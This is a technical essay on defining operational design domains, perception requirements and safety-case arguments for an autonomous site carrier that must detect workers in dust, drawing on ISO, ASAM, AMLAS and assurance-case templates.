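ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, is the international standard for specifying the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated road vehicle. The draft version, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), sorts all conditions into three classes. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as the drivable area, its surface and its junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including the vehicle itself.

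HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study for the British Department for Transport, criticises the same grouping in PAS 1883, the British specification behind the ISO standard. It argues that connectivity should have its own class because an operator can design and control a radio network but not the weather.

For the carrier, the draft's rules matter more than its headings. Whoever writes the ODD must provide an objective measurement for every attribute. A broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so an ODD that lists "rainfall" without further detail includes cloudbursts. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, its developer must specify "light rain", which the draft defines as less than 2.5 mm/h. That term is acceptable because it stands for a measurement, and "light dust" would be too if someone defined it the same way.

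Limits can depend on one another. In ISO's example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also include a duration, such as at most two minutes of heavy rain. Tests should cover operation inside the ODD, crossing its boundary, and behaviour outside it, where the vehicle should not start driving itself.

The published standard does not cover test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them, so the carrier's developer has to supply both. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) offers practical help with writing the domain specification.

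An ODD that software will read needs a stricter format than one written for people. In April 2025, ASAM, a standards association for automotive development and testing, released OpenODD 1.0.0, which expresses an ODD as structured text, as a table or in a language for simulation scenarios (ASAM, 2025). Software can then check whether a planned test lies inside the domain. In the concept paper that preceded OpenODD, ASAM asked for a unit with every number except pure ratios, and for a boundary that puts every situation either inside or outside the domain.

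The concept paper also introduces two ways to treat conditions that the ODD does not mention. In **permissive** mode, an unmentioned condition is inside the domain, and in **restrictive** mode it is outside. A blank ODD therefore allows everything in the underlying list of attributes if the mode is permissive, and nothing if it is restrictive. A developer can also mix the two modes.

Suppose the carrier's ODD covers dust and rain but omits smoke, and a grass fire starts beside the track. A restrictive ODD is the safer default for a vehicle that works among people because it excludes smoke, whereas a permissive one lets the carrier drive on. But this protection depends on smoke being on the list of attributes. Otherwise, the carrier has no smoke reading to compare with a limit, and every condition it does measure may look acceptable. ASAM accepts that no such list can be exhaustive.

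### What road taxonomies leave out

Road taxonomies describe lanes, roundabouts and traffic signs in detail. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, found that these taxonomies mention road geometry and surfaces but neglect rugged terrain, dense forest and complex landscapes. Their own taxonomy covers land and air, and grades environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). The grades are a convenient summary for managers, but testers still need the measured values behind them.

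Another gap appears in farming, where the job a tractor or harvester is doing determines its speed, path and timing. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh layer, for the work process, to the six that the road-vehicle project PEGASUS uses to describe driving scenarios. The layers also suit the carrier, as these illustrative entries show.

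| Layer | On a public road | At the carrier's site |
|---|---|---|
| Road topology | Lanes, bends, junctions | Dirt track, slopes, ruts, soft edges |
| Infrastructure | Signs, traffic lights | Earth banks, marker posts, fuel point |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks | Fresh excavation, heaps of spoil |
| Dynamic objects | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Haul trucks, excavators, workers on foot |
| Environmental conditions | Light, rain, fog | Light, rain, fog, dust |
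| Digital information | Maps, radio messages | Positioning corrections, terrain map |
| Work process | None | Loading, dumping, following a truck |

The process layer matters for perception because the work itself creates many of the conditions that impair it. For example, an excavator raises dust whenever it fills the carrier, and weather records do not include that dust.

Felske and colleagues then compare the ODD with logical scenarios, which describe a situation through ranges of values, and repeat the comparison until the two agree. For example, a scenario might have the carrier follow a loaded truck at 20 to 40 m on a dry track. If the truck's dust cuts visibility to 30 m and the ODD requires 50 m, the scenario conflicts with the ODD. The developer must lengthen the gap, slow the carrier or extend the ODD, and then repeat the comparison. Felske and colleagues demonstrate their framework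 only on constructed examples, which are not enough to show that it finds omissions experienced engineers would miss.

Underground mines need different additions. *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)* (Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues, 2022) compares PAS 1883 with ISO 17757, the safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, and adds what the road list lacks. Rainfall, for example, is little use for describing a tunnel beyond its entrance, but the water it leaves on the floor matters. ODD-UM also has entries for tunnel lighting, ventilation, electrical supply, working areas, and passing places on single-lane routes.

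The taxonomy's most useful addition for assurance is the autonomous operating zone, an area where machines may drive themselves and an access system controls who else enters. It separates physical barriers, such as guards and chains, from digital ones, such as light curtains, geofences and tags. Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues note that digital infrastructure needs communication links. An ODD that relies on tags to keep people away from the carrier should therefore specify what happens when a link fails or a visitor has no tag.

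Felske and colleagues describe two further sources. The Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table, a mining-industry group, wrote Performance Requirement 5A (PR-5A, 2024) for systems that prevent collisions between mining vehicles, people and equipment. PR-5A works back from unwanted events to the conditions in which a system must prevent them. Its storyboards cover tailgating, blind approaches, congested zones and people entering a work area. They also describe how the system should behave and which environmental factors may interfere. Starting from events is a good way to find attributes that a list of weather types would miss, such as the height of a bank that hides a worker.

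PR-5A distinguishes technology that raises an operator's awareness, technology that gives advice, and technology that intervenes. The carrier has no driver on board, so a warning helps only if a remote operator has time to react. In most close encounters, the carrier has to intervene by itself.

NATO's AMSP-06 (2021) sets out the architecture for a computer model of where a military vehicle can travel. The model combines soil strength, moisture, slope, obstacles and weather with a simulation of the vehicle, and produces maps of the probability of getting through. Each terrain value can carry a label showing whether it was measured, inferred or assumed. The carrier's developer could easily label the terrain values in the ODD the same way. The ODD may state that a track is firm, but an assessor should know whether anyone has tested the soil since the last rain. A mobility map mainly shows whether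 the vehicle can cross the ground, and provides no evidence that the camera will detect a person standing there.

### A domain table for the carrier

The table below sets limits for the carrier at its full speed of 8 m/s. All are illustrative except the rain limit, which is ISO's upper limit for light rain. Even that limit needs to be tested on this vehicle. The last column gives the reading at which the carrier starts to respond, and the margin is the difference between that reading and the limit.

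| Condition | Limit | Measurement on board | Response starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient light | At least 400 lux | Upward-facing light sensor | 500 lux |
| Sun angle | Sun at least 25° from the camera's line of sight | Calculation from time, position and planned heading; share of saturated pixels as a check | 30° |
| Dust | Visibility of at least 50 m, over the next 20 m of track | Loss of lidar signal from reflective posts at known distances | 70 m |
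| Rain | Less than 2.5 mm/h | Optical rain sensor, one-minute average | 2.0 mm/h |
| Ground state | Friction coefficient of at least 0.4, no standing water | Wheel slip during gentle braking; camera and lidar for water | 0.5, or any water ahead |
| Positioning quality | Horizontal error of at most 0.5 m, 95% of the time | Receiver's error estimate, compared with motion from lidar and wheels | 0.3 m |

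The dust limit shows how such a number can arise. The lidar in the earlier extinction example can just detect a dark target at 200 m in clear air. Setting the signal that remains in dust equal to the detectable minimum gives the visibility at which a target at distance *R* disappears:

*V* = 3.912 *R* / ln(200/*R*).

For a worker at 17.7 m, this is about 29 m. A limit of 50 m leaves roughly eight times the minimum signal. If the carrier can overestimate visibility by 20%, a true 50 m can appear as 60 m. Another 10 m allows for dust that thickens while the carrier slows down, so the response starts at 70 m.

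At a lower speed of 4 m/s, the carrier travels half as far before its brakes act and a quarter as far while braking, so the detection distance it needs is at most 8.85 m. The formula then gives 11 m, so the developer could propose a second, slower mode with a limit of 25 m, much as a road vehicle may drive in rain at reduced speed. Both figures assume evenly spread dust and concern only whether an echo arrives. A perception model may still fail to recognise a person from that echo.

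The visibility measurement can also be wrong. At 50 m visibility, the echo from a post 20 m away falls to about 4% of its clear-air strength. Mud on the lidar window weakens the echo further, so the carrier underestimates visibility and errs towards caution. The dangerous mistake is to calibrate the clear-air value through a dirty window. If the film passes half the light each way and someone later cleans the window, every echo appears four times as strong as it should. A true visibility of 50 m then reads as 90 m, and the carrier continues at full speed. The site procedure therefore needs a cleaning step before each calibration.

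The sun's angle needs a different kind of margin because it changes much faster when the carrier turns than when the sun moves. At top speed on a bend of 40 m radius, the carrier turns by more than 11° a second, which uses up a 5° margin in under half a second. The carrier has to calculate the angle for the route ahead, because its present heading gives almost no warning.

Positioning has a similar time limit. Suppose the satellite signal disappears at the 0.3 m response point, and the position estimate then drifts by 1% of the distance travelled. The error reaches 0.5 m after another 20 m, or 2.5 seconds at top speed. The receiver's own error estimate may not reveal a falsified signal, so the table adds a comparison with the other sensors.

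Separate rows also leave out combinations of conditions. Dust at night, for example, degraded the Brazilian camera models' performance far more than dust or darkness alone. A slower mode might allow darkness or dust, but it should exclude both together until tests support the combination. The table also assumes that all the carrier's sensors are clean and working. If the radar were faulty, the developer would need a table with narrower limits. HORIBA MIRA recommends tying each ODD to a minimum equipment list, which names the parts that must work in that mode.

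### When the site differs from the design

HORIBA MIRA argues that the operator should describe the conditions at the site, the target operating domain, separately from the ODD.

Its example is a road vehicle whose ODD includes roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 m. If a route has only roundabouts of 4 to 15 m, the design covers the route, and the developer has tested more than this route needs. If a survey then finds one with a radius of 3.8 m, that roundabout is outside the ODD. Someone has to remove the mismatch before deployment, either by extending the ODD or changing the target domain.

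Suppose a week of measurements shows that the carrier has 30 m of visibility behind haul trucks on one dry stretch. The developer can design and test the slower mode, which extends the ODD. The site manager can instead change the conditions by watering the track, enforcing a longer gap behind trucks or closing that stretch to the carrier. Declaring the dust outside the ODD does not by itself reduce the dust or keep the carrier out of it.

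The comparison between the two domains follows two rules:

- Each range in the ODD must be at least as wide as the corresponding range in the target domain.
- The description of the target domain must be at least as detailed as the ODD. If the carrier's ODD treats dust by day and dust by night differently, a site survey that records only "dust" cannot show whether the carrier fits.

HORIBA MIRA would require the ODD to include any object or condition that the vehicle can reasonably be expected to meet and that might directly make it brake or swerve immediately. A developer could exclude heavy rain, because the vehicle has time for a controlled stop, but not e-scooters on a university campus, because they may cut in front of the vehicle even if the ODD excludes them. By the same reasoning, the carrier's ODD has to include crouching workers, even if site rules forbid crouching near the track.

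Dust falls between these cases. The carrier cannot collide with a dust cloud, but the cloud behind a passing truck can hide a worker within about a second, which leaves no time for the unhurried stop that justifies excluding rain. HORIBA MIRA makes a comparable exception for waves that break over a sea wall. Sudden dust clouds therefore belong in the domain and in the tests, even if the carrier can only respond by braking.

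A description of the target domain is only as good as the survey behind it. A summer survey would miss winter weather and winter clothing. Historical weather records help with rain and temperature, but they will not show how much dust rises when a contractor switches to heavier trucks. Probabilistic domain models can also describe how often each condition occurs.

The HORIBA MIRA study's strictest proposal is to run most whole-vehicle tests on the actual route or a validated copy of it. Some of the people consulted objected that this would prevent developers from gaining approval once and deploying anywhere. The study responds that current systems cannot be trusted to extrapolate from one place to another as human drivers do. That is persuasive for a fixed bus route, but on a construction site, excavators may have moved the route by the next morning. The carrier's target domain therefore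 needs ranges, with limits such as the steepest slope and narrowest track, and a daily check that the site is still within them. Tests should cover the most difficult layouts those ranges allow.

Even a good comparison does not anticipate every condition the vehicle will meet. HORIBA MIRA and ISO also use the term "current operating domain" for the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ODD monitoring compares these conditions with the ODD during operation.

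### Does a human description fit a neural network?

Every row of the carrier's table describes conditions in terms meaningful to people. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and that the range of inputs it handles correctly need not match any human list of conditions. In one of their examples, a detector labels street art on a building as a bus, and no limit in lux or mm/h would have flagged the street art. In another, the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, an automated car repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost the information about her path.

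Ryan and McDermid argue that tightening the description, testing more unusual cases and adding training data will close some gaps but may create false confidence. They would use the human ODD to design the model, then probe the model to find where it works. Engineers would handle the gaps elsewhere in the system where possible, and retrain only when a gap is dangerous and they have no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid admit they do not know how feasible this is. Retraining may also shift the model's actual domain, in which case the probing would have to start again.

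The Brazilian results support part of the objection, since daytime dust did less harm than a human driver would expect. But the results for dust at night show that human categories can still be useful for identifying serious failures. The table is still necessary because a site manager cannot plan a shift around arrays of numbers. However, an assessor should not infer that perception works whenever all six readings are within their limits.

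The developer could also set limits on the sensor data, such as a maximum share of saturated pixels, a minimum contrast, or a minimum number of lidar points per square metre of ground. These properties are closer to what the network receives, and they change in response to causes nobody listed, such as smoke or a scratched lens. However, they describe the whole image and ignore its content. The photograph of the street art may be sharp and well lit, and a kneeling worker covers too few pixels to change the average contrast.

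Another reply is to derive the domain from records. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded operating condition as a point **x***ᵢ* in a space with one dimension per parameter. For the carrier, a point could hold the light level, visibility, rain rate and so on at one moment. Around each point they place a smooth bump,

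*αᵢ*(**x**) = exp(−½ (**x** − **x***ᵢ*)ᵀ **Σ***ᵢ*⁻¹ (**x** − **x***ᵢ*)),

which equals 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix **Σ***ᵢ* sets its width, which is larger where records lie close together and smaller around isolated ones. The bumps combine into one score between 0 and 1:

*α*(**x**) = 1 − ∏*ᵢ* (1 − *αᵢ*(**x**)).

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition counts as inside the domain when its score reaches a threshold, which the method sets using held-back records. If engineers know that certain conditions lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the most influential bumps until the scores there are low enough to exclude those conditions.

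This handles combinations better than separate limits do. If the carrier has driven in bright dust and in clear darkness, separate limits on light and dust also allow dusty darkness. The bumps exclude that combination because no record lies near it.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. They set the threshold so that it should wrongly exclude at most 10% of new conditions similar to the recorded ones. More than 99% of the test conditions inside the derived domains were also inside the known domains. But the derived domains covered only 59% and 46% of the test conditions inside the known domains, because large parts of the known domains were missing from the records. In a separate test, the team removed a region from the domain and measured how many of its points each method wrongly included.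 A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the data, included 54.7%. The new method included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from the removed region.

In a five-dimensional test with sparse data and a fixed threshold, the derived domain overlapped the true one by at most 3% with the default bump width, but by up to 59% with a narrower one. The carrier's table already has six conditions, one more than that test. A more fundamental limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds conditions where data are dense, and these are not necessarily safe. If the carrier spent a month in thick dust without meeting anyone, the method would include thick dust in its domain with no evidence that the carrier was safe around people there.

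The method is also based on recorded operating parameters, not on the network's representation of the scene, so it only partly addresses Ryan and McDermid's objection. The carrier's developer could go further by taking the conditions in which the perception model missed people and entering them as forbidden points. This would bring the derived domain closer to the one in which the model works, but only to the extent that the parameters distinguish cases where the model misses a worker from cases where it detects one. If the model misses people because they are kneeling, and the records contain only light, dust and rain, the same point in the space will be both allowed and forbidden.

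## Setting perception requirements and building the safety argument

Engineers must set a detection distance and a permitted miss rate for the carrier's perception model, and they cannot determine either from the model alone. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024) reports on a seminar whose participants wanted engineers to derive a learned component's performance figures from the safety requirements of the whole system.

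### From the hazard to a detection distance

The hazard is that the carrier, travelling at 8 m/s, drives into a worker on the track. For half a second after the decisive sensor measurement, while the computer processes the data and the brakes build up pressure, the carrier keeps its speed. It then slows at 3 m/s². With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 8 × 0.5 + 64/6 = 14.7 m.

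Adding a 3 m margin brings the total to 17.7 m, the same distance to the worker used in the earlier fog and dust calculations. The model must have detected her by the time the vehicle is that close. The figure changes considerably with its inputs.

| Case | Speed | Delay | Deceleration | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier as designed | 8 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 17.7 m |
| Slower computer or brakes | 8 m/s | 1.0 s | 3 m/s² | 21.7 m |
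| Weaker braking | 8 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 23.0 m |
| Half speed | 4 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 7.7 m |

A 10% downhill slope is enough to cause the weaker braking, because gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of the deceleration. The developer must therefore base the calculation on the steepest slope in the ODD or make the carrier descend more slowly.

The 3 m margin has to cover errors in the measured distance, the part of the carrier that projects in front of the sensor, and the worker's own movement. It may be enough for someone who stands still or crosses the track. But someone who walks towards the carrier at 1.5 m/s covers 4.8 m in the 3.2 seconds the carrier takes to stop, which is more than the margin. If people at the site walk along the track, the developer needs a longer detection distance or a lower carrier speed.

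Even a perfect perception model cannot prevent some collisions. If a worker steps out from behind a parked excavator 10 m ahead, a carrier travelling at 8 m/s cannot stop in time, even if the model detects her immediately, but one travelling at 4 m/s can. The hazard therefore also calls for a requirement that the planner slow the carrier wherever a parked machine hides the edge of the track.

### How often the model may miss someone

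Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, address a comparable problem for a road vehicle that must detect stop signs. They first set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then use the number of signs the vehicle meets over that distance to calculate the tolerable probability of missing any one sign.

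For the carrier, the equivalent of a sign is an encounter: a person is on its path or about to step onto it, and the sensors have a clear enough line of sight for the carrier to stop in time. The model misses the encounter if it has not reported the person by 17.7 m. The tolerable probability of a miss is

*p* = *H* / (*N* × *c*),

where *H* is the tolerable number of collisions per hour, *N* is the number of encounters per hour, and *c* is the share of misses that end in a collision. As an illustration, take one collision per million hours, two encounters in a ten-hour shift, and a collision after one miss in ten because the other nine people get out of the way. Then *p* = 10⁻⁶ / (0.2 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 20,000 encounters.

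The value of *c* is the easiest to get wrong. On a noisy site where people wear hearing protection, half of the misses might end in a collision, which would tighten the limit to one in 100,000. At the tolerable collision rate, a single carrier working 4,000 hours a year would hit someone about once in 250 years, but a fleet of 50 would do so about once in five. Someone responsible for the site has to judge whether that is acceptable, because it can't be settled by calculation.

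The limit should apply to each condition separately. If a tenth of all encounters happen in dust and the model misses nobody in clear air, it could miss one person in 2,000 in dust and still meet the limit on average, with all of the risk falling on the people who work behind the haul trucks.

### Why frame-by-frame error rates mislead

Developers usually measure a model's errors one frame at a time. Multiplying the per-frame miss rates gives the miss rate per encounter only if misses in different frames are independent. Suppose a worker comes into view 25.7 m ahead, and the carrier reaches the 17.7 m point one second later. A lidar with ten scans a second gives the model ten chances to detect her in that time. If the model misses her in 30% of frames in dust, and the misses are independent, it misses her in all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about one in 170,000, which would comfortably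 meet the requirement.

But the cloud that hides her in one frame is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that the cloud hides her for the whole second in 10% of dusty encounters, and that the model misses her in about 22% of frames in the rest. The average miss rate over all frames is still 30%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now about one in ten, some 17,000 times higher than the first answer. The same reasoning applies to mud on a sensor, low sun, and a kneeling posture the model never learned to recognise.

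Testers therefore have to count whole encounters and record how long each run of missed frames lasts. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to a car that keeps itself centred in a motorway lane. They trace a limit on the car's behaviour to limits on the model that detects lane markings.

| Level | Requirement in the road-vehicle case |
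|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Keep the sideways position error from exceeding 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall (the share of real markings found) above 0.910; precision (the share of reported markings that are real) above 0.995 |

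The step from perception to model is the hardest. Shahbeigi and colleagues want the probability of failure across the 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent, a model that was wrong in 86% of frames would meet that limit, which is absurd. They instead assume that an error becomes 1.05 times as likely with each frame it persists, and arrive at a maximum error rate of 2.7% per frame, or an accuracy of 0.973.

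They then adopt 0.889, which allows four times as many errors. They say this balances the requirement against other safeguards in the vehicle and test results, but they specify neither. The limits on recall and precision still come from the stricter 2.7%. They leave the full derivation to later work, so a reader cannot check the growth model. A further requirement limits the mean *squared* error to 0.66 m, although a squared error should be in square metres. Even with the units corrected, a limit on the average would not rule out single large errors. The study is a good example of how to lay out the steps from hazard to model. It also shows how an assessor can find a weak step, because it states where each number comes from.

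Two of its proposals suit the carrier well. One is a fixed format for requirements, which makes the writer state the context, the quantity measured, the limit, the number of inputs it covers, the permitted failure probability and the confidence. In that format, the carrier's requirement might read:

> By day, in dust with visibility of 50 to 100 m, the perception model shall report any person on or entering the planned path before the distance to that person falls to 17.7 m. The miss rate, counted per whole encounter, shall be at most 1 in 20,000, at 95% confidence.

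The other proposal is to treat systematic failures differently from random ones. If a certain input makes the model fail every time, a low average failure rate does not make that failure acceptable, because it will recur whenever the input does. Shahbeigi and colleagues hold that any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and that the team must then go back through the safety process. If the carrier's model repeatedly misses people who kneel, the developer may not excuse those misses as part of the one in 20,000.

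### AMLAS, stage by stage

Paterson and colleagues describe AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It runs alongside development in six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the safety argument. Their stop-sign detector is a constructed example, but it shows clearly what the work involves.

1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the component, the system around it and the operating environment, then allocate safety requirements to the component. These documents are the evidence. The detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 m, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.
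2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into measures that a machine-learning developer can use, for both normal performance and robustness. The detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed, false and badly placed detections. It must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The evidence is an expert review, or a simulation, which shows that the translated requirements still achieve the original ones.
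3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The evidence consists of a justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team collected and processed the data, and the results of checks. In the example the images come from Germany but the vehicle will drive in the UK, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. Too few images show heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones.
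4. **Learning.** Developers train many candidate models and test them on data held back for the purpose. They choose the model with the best trade-off between missed and false signs. A log of design decisions and the internal test results form the evidence.
5. **Verification.** Testers use data that the developers have never seen, with a deliberate excess of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The evidence is the test results, a justification of the test data, and sometimes a mathematical proof. A proof can establish that fog up to a certain strength does not change the model's answer for a given set of images, but such methods do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use.
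6. **Deployment.** The team logs its assumptions about the vehicle's hardware and surroundings, checks the hardware against them and tests the integrated system. In the example, the vehicle's computer runs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. This stage also covers monitoring in service.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If verification shows that the carrier's model misses people in the dust on one haul road, the team may have to revise the robustness requirement, collect more data and retrain the model.

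The example also makes the mistake described above, because it starts with a tolerable number of missed signs and ends with a percentage of frames. Suppose a detector finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear, and never finds the twentieth. If all the signs appear in about the same number of frames, the detector meets the 95% requirement, but the car drives through one stop sign in 20. The limit on false reports has a similar weakness, since at ten frames a second a 1% rate allows an average of six frames with false reports a minute. Paterson and colleagues recognise that the software after the detector combines several frames, and that the number of detections it needs should shape the requirement, but their requirement does not limit how failures may cluster.

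The robustness requirement for the carrier also needs physical units. In the example, fog has a strength between 0 and 1 in an image-processing model, and the detector fails above 0.5. A site manager can use this limit only after someone has related 0.5 to a visibility in metres.

Engineers have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications are good evidence that teams outside York can follow the method, but they do not show that the resulting systems are safer. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the developer still needs a wider safety case that covers the brakes, speed limits and site rules.

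### An assurance case for people in dust

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at the consultancy Adelard wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a set of argument templates, for the British defence laboratory Dstl. One of the two uses they had in mind was a driverless vehicle that carries equipment over roads and grass, similar to the carrier. Their notation has three main elements. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is the facts that support it, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. A short case for the carrier could look like this.

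| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The perception model detects people in moderate dust: by day, at 50 to 100 m visibility, it misses at most one encounter in 20,000. |
| Argument | The claim follows if the model met the limit in tests, if the dust and people in the tests match those at the site, and if the carrier runs the same model with the same sensors. |
| Evidence | 300 staged encounters with a mannequin, without a miss; a month of visibility records from the site; a repeat of the tests on the carrier's own computer. |

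The case is easy to challenge, even though it looks tidy. Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a case a **defeater** and distinguish two types. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false.

The claim does not define "person". If the developer tested only a standing mannequin, the claim should cover only standing people, and a site where mechanics kneel beside the track needs a claim that covers kneeling people too. The visibility range is also ambiguous, because visibility can average 60 m over the next stretch of track even when there is a dense cloud directly in front of the worker.

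**The argument.** All three conditions could be true and the claim still false. For instance, the dust filter may delete the weak echoes from dark, dirty clothing but keep those from a clean mannequin. Bloomfield and colleagues require a *side claim* that explains why the conditions together are sufficient. They note that people often omit it for brevity, although a real case needs it. Writing the side claim in this case would have forced the developer to consider the filter.

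An argument that relies on redundant sensors also needs evidence that they fail independently. In one of the templates' examples, two cameras each miss 15% of vehicles, and the case claims that both miss the same vehicle 2% of the time. The templates support this claim with an analysis of independence, which the carrier's developer probably could not provide for a camera and a lidar in the same dust cloud.

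At 95% confidence, 300 runs without a miss support an upper limit on the miss rate of about one in 100, not one in 20,000. Testing with one mannequin behind one truck also covers little of the variety of people and dust at the site. A single run in which the model misses a kneeling mannequin would be a rebutting defeater for any claim that included kneeling people.

Bloomfield and colleagues treat the trustworthiness of the evidence as a separate claim. Suppose testers measured visibility with the carrier's lidar while its window had the film of mud from the earlier example. They would then measure a true visibility of 100 m as about 53 m. This error is on the side of caution in service, but in the test records it makes easy runs look hard, so the model seems better in dust than it is.

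The templates also list ways to respond to defeaters of this kind: audits of the test equipment, scenarios based on past incidents, more varied data, and comparisons between the test data and the real environment. For the carrier, the developer could measure visibility with a separate instrument, add kneeling and crouching mannequins in dirty clothing, and narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. Each answer adds claims and evidence to the case. Unanswered defeaters stay visible in it, so the person who signs the case knows which doubts remain. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating a numerical level of confidence as a research topic, and expect that in many cases people will simply judge whether the remaining doubt matters.

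### Confirmation bias

Whoever writes an assurance case knows from the start which conclusion it should reach. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. Nancy Leveson made this criticism of safety cases in 2011 and argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod military aircraft is a severe example of the problem. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that the case had missed the dangers behind the fire.

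The carrier's developer faces the same temptation in smaller ways. After months of work, an engineer who sees the model miss a mannequin may decide that the dust was thicker than "moderate" and exclude the run. Each exclusion may be plausible, but together they can remove every failure from the record. The developer can guard against this by setting the visibility range, the definition of a miss and the grounds for exclusion before the first run.

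Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the possible sources of doubt in a case, and note that methods to reduce it exist but are outside their scope. They suggest recording defeaters openly and writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They also held two workshops in 2020 where outside specialists helped find defeaters. AMLAS adds another safeguard by requiring verification data to be independent of the development team.

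Experience in service can also correct a safety case. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a proposal to attach measurable indicators to individual claims and update confidence as data arrive. If site staff report that the carrier failed to detect someone three times, the claim about detecting people in dust loses support even though nobody was hurt.

A developer can fill a safety case with defeaters that are easy to answer, and a colleague who writes the counter-case under the same deadline may not challenge it hard. Adelard's templates received favourable feedback, but it included no comparison to show whether cases with defeaters contain fewer errors. The most convincing arrangement is probably an assessor who can see the raw test data, order new runs, and reject the case without losing money.

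### What the standards and laws require

Three of the best-known standards come from the car industry. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but performs too poorly for the situation, for example by missing an object in dust. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the evaluation of autonomous products. ISO 17757 applies to mining and earth-moving machines, and ISO 18497 to farm machines.

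| Document | Edition | Scope | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Road vehicles only | Find the conditions that trigger poor performance, set criteria for the remaining risk and show that the vehicle meets them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Road vehicles only | Safety requirements, suitable data, tests and an assurance argument for AI components |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Mainly road vehicles | A safety case with claims, argument and evidence, but no fixed pass mark |
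| ISO 17757 | Second edition, 2019 | Earth-moving and mining machines | Risk assessment, and safety requirements for the machine and its supporting systems, including perception, positioning and communications |
| ISO 18497 | 2024, in four parts | Farm machines | Design principles, protection against hitting obstacles, autonomous operating zones and verification |

ISO 17757 is the closest match for the carrier on a construction site. It gives less guidance on learned models, so the developer can borrow the reasoning of ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 while stating clearly that both were written for road vehicles. Neither provides the target figure. Troubitsyna and colleagues note that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable, so the developer and the site must justify their target of one in 20,000 themselves.

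According to Bloomfield and colleagues, British defence policy under Defence Standard 00-056 requires duty holders to accept that the system has met its safety requirements. This typically includes showing that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The US Department of Defense guidebook recommends assurance cases, AMLAS and recording defeaters, but it is not binding. It also warns that assurance cases take considerable time and money, become hard to manage for complex systems, and make overall confidence difficult to assess.

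The EU Machinery Regulation is legally binding and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires autonomous mobile machines to operate in an enclosed zone with protective devices, use equipment that detects people and other obstacles, or both. A carrier that shares its track with pedestrians will depend on detection.

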